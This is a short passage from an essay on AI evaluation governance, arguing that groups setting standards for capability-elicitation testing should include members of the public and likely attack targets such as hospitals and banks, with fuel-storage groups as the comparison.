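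The group would also need members to represent people who neither build the product nor work with it. The fuel-storage groups had no such members. For AI, they might include hospitals, banks and others that attackers could target, as well as members of the public. They could contribute little to the choice of a scaffold or a fine-tuning method. But how much testing is enough depends partly on how much risk other people should have to bear, and elicitation specialists have no special authority to decide that.
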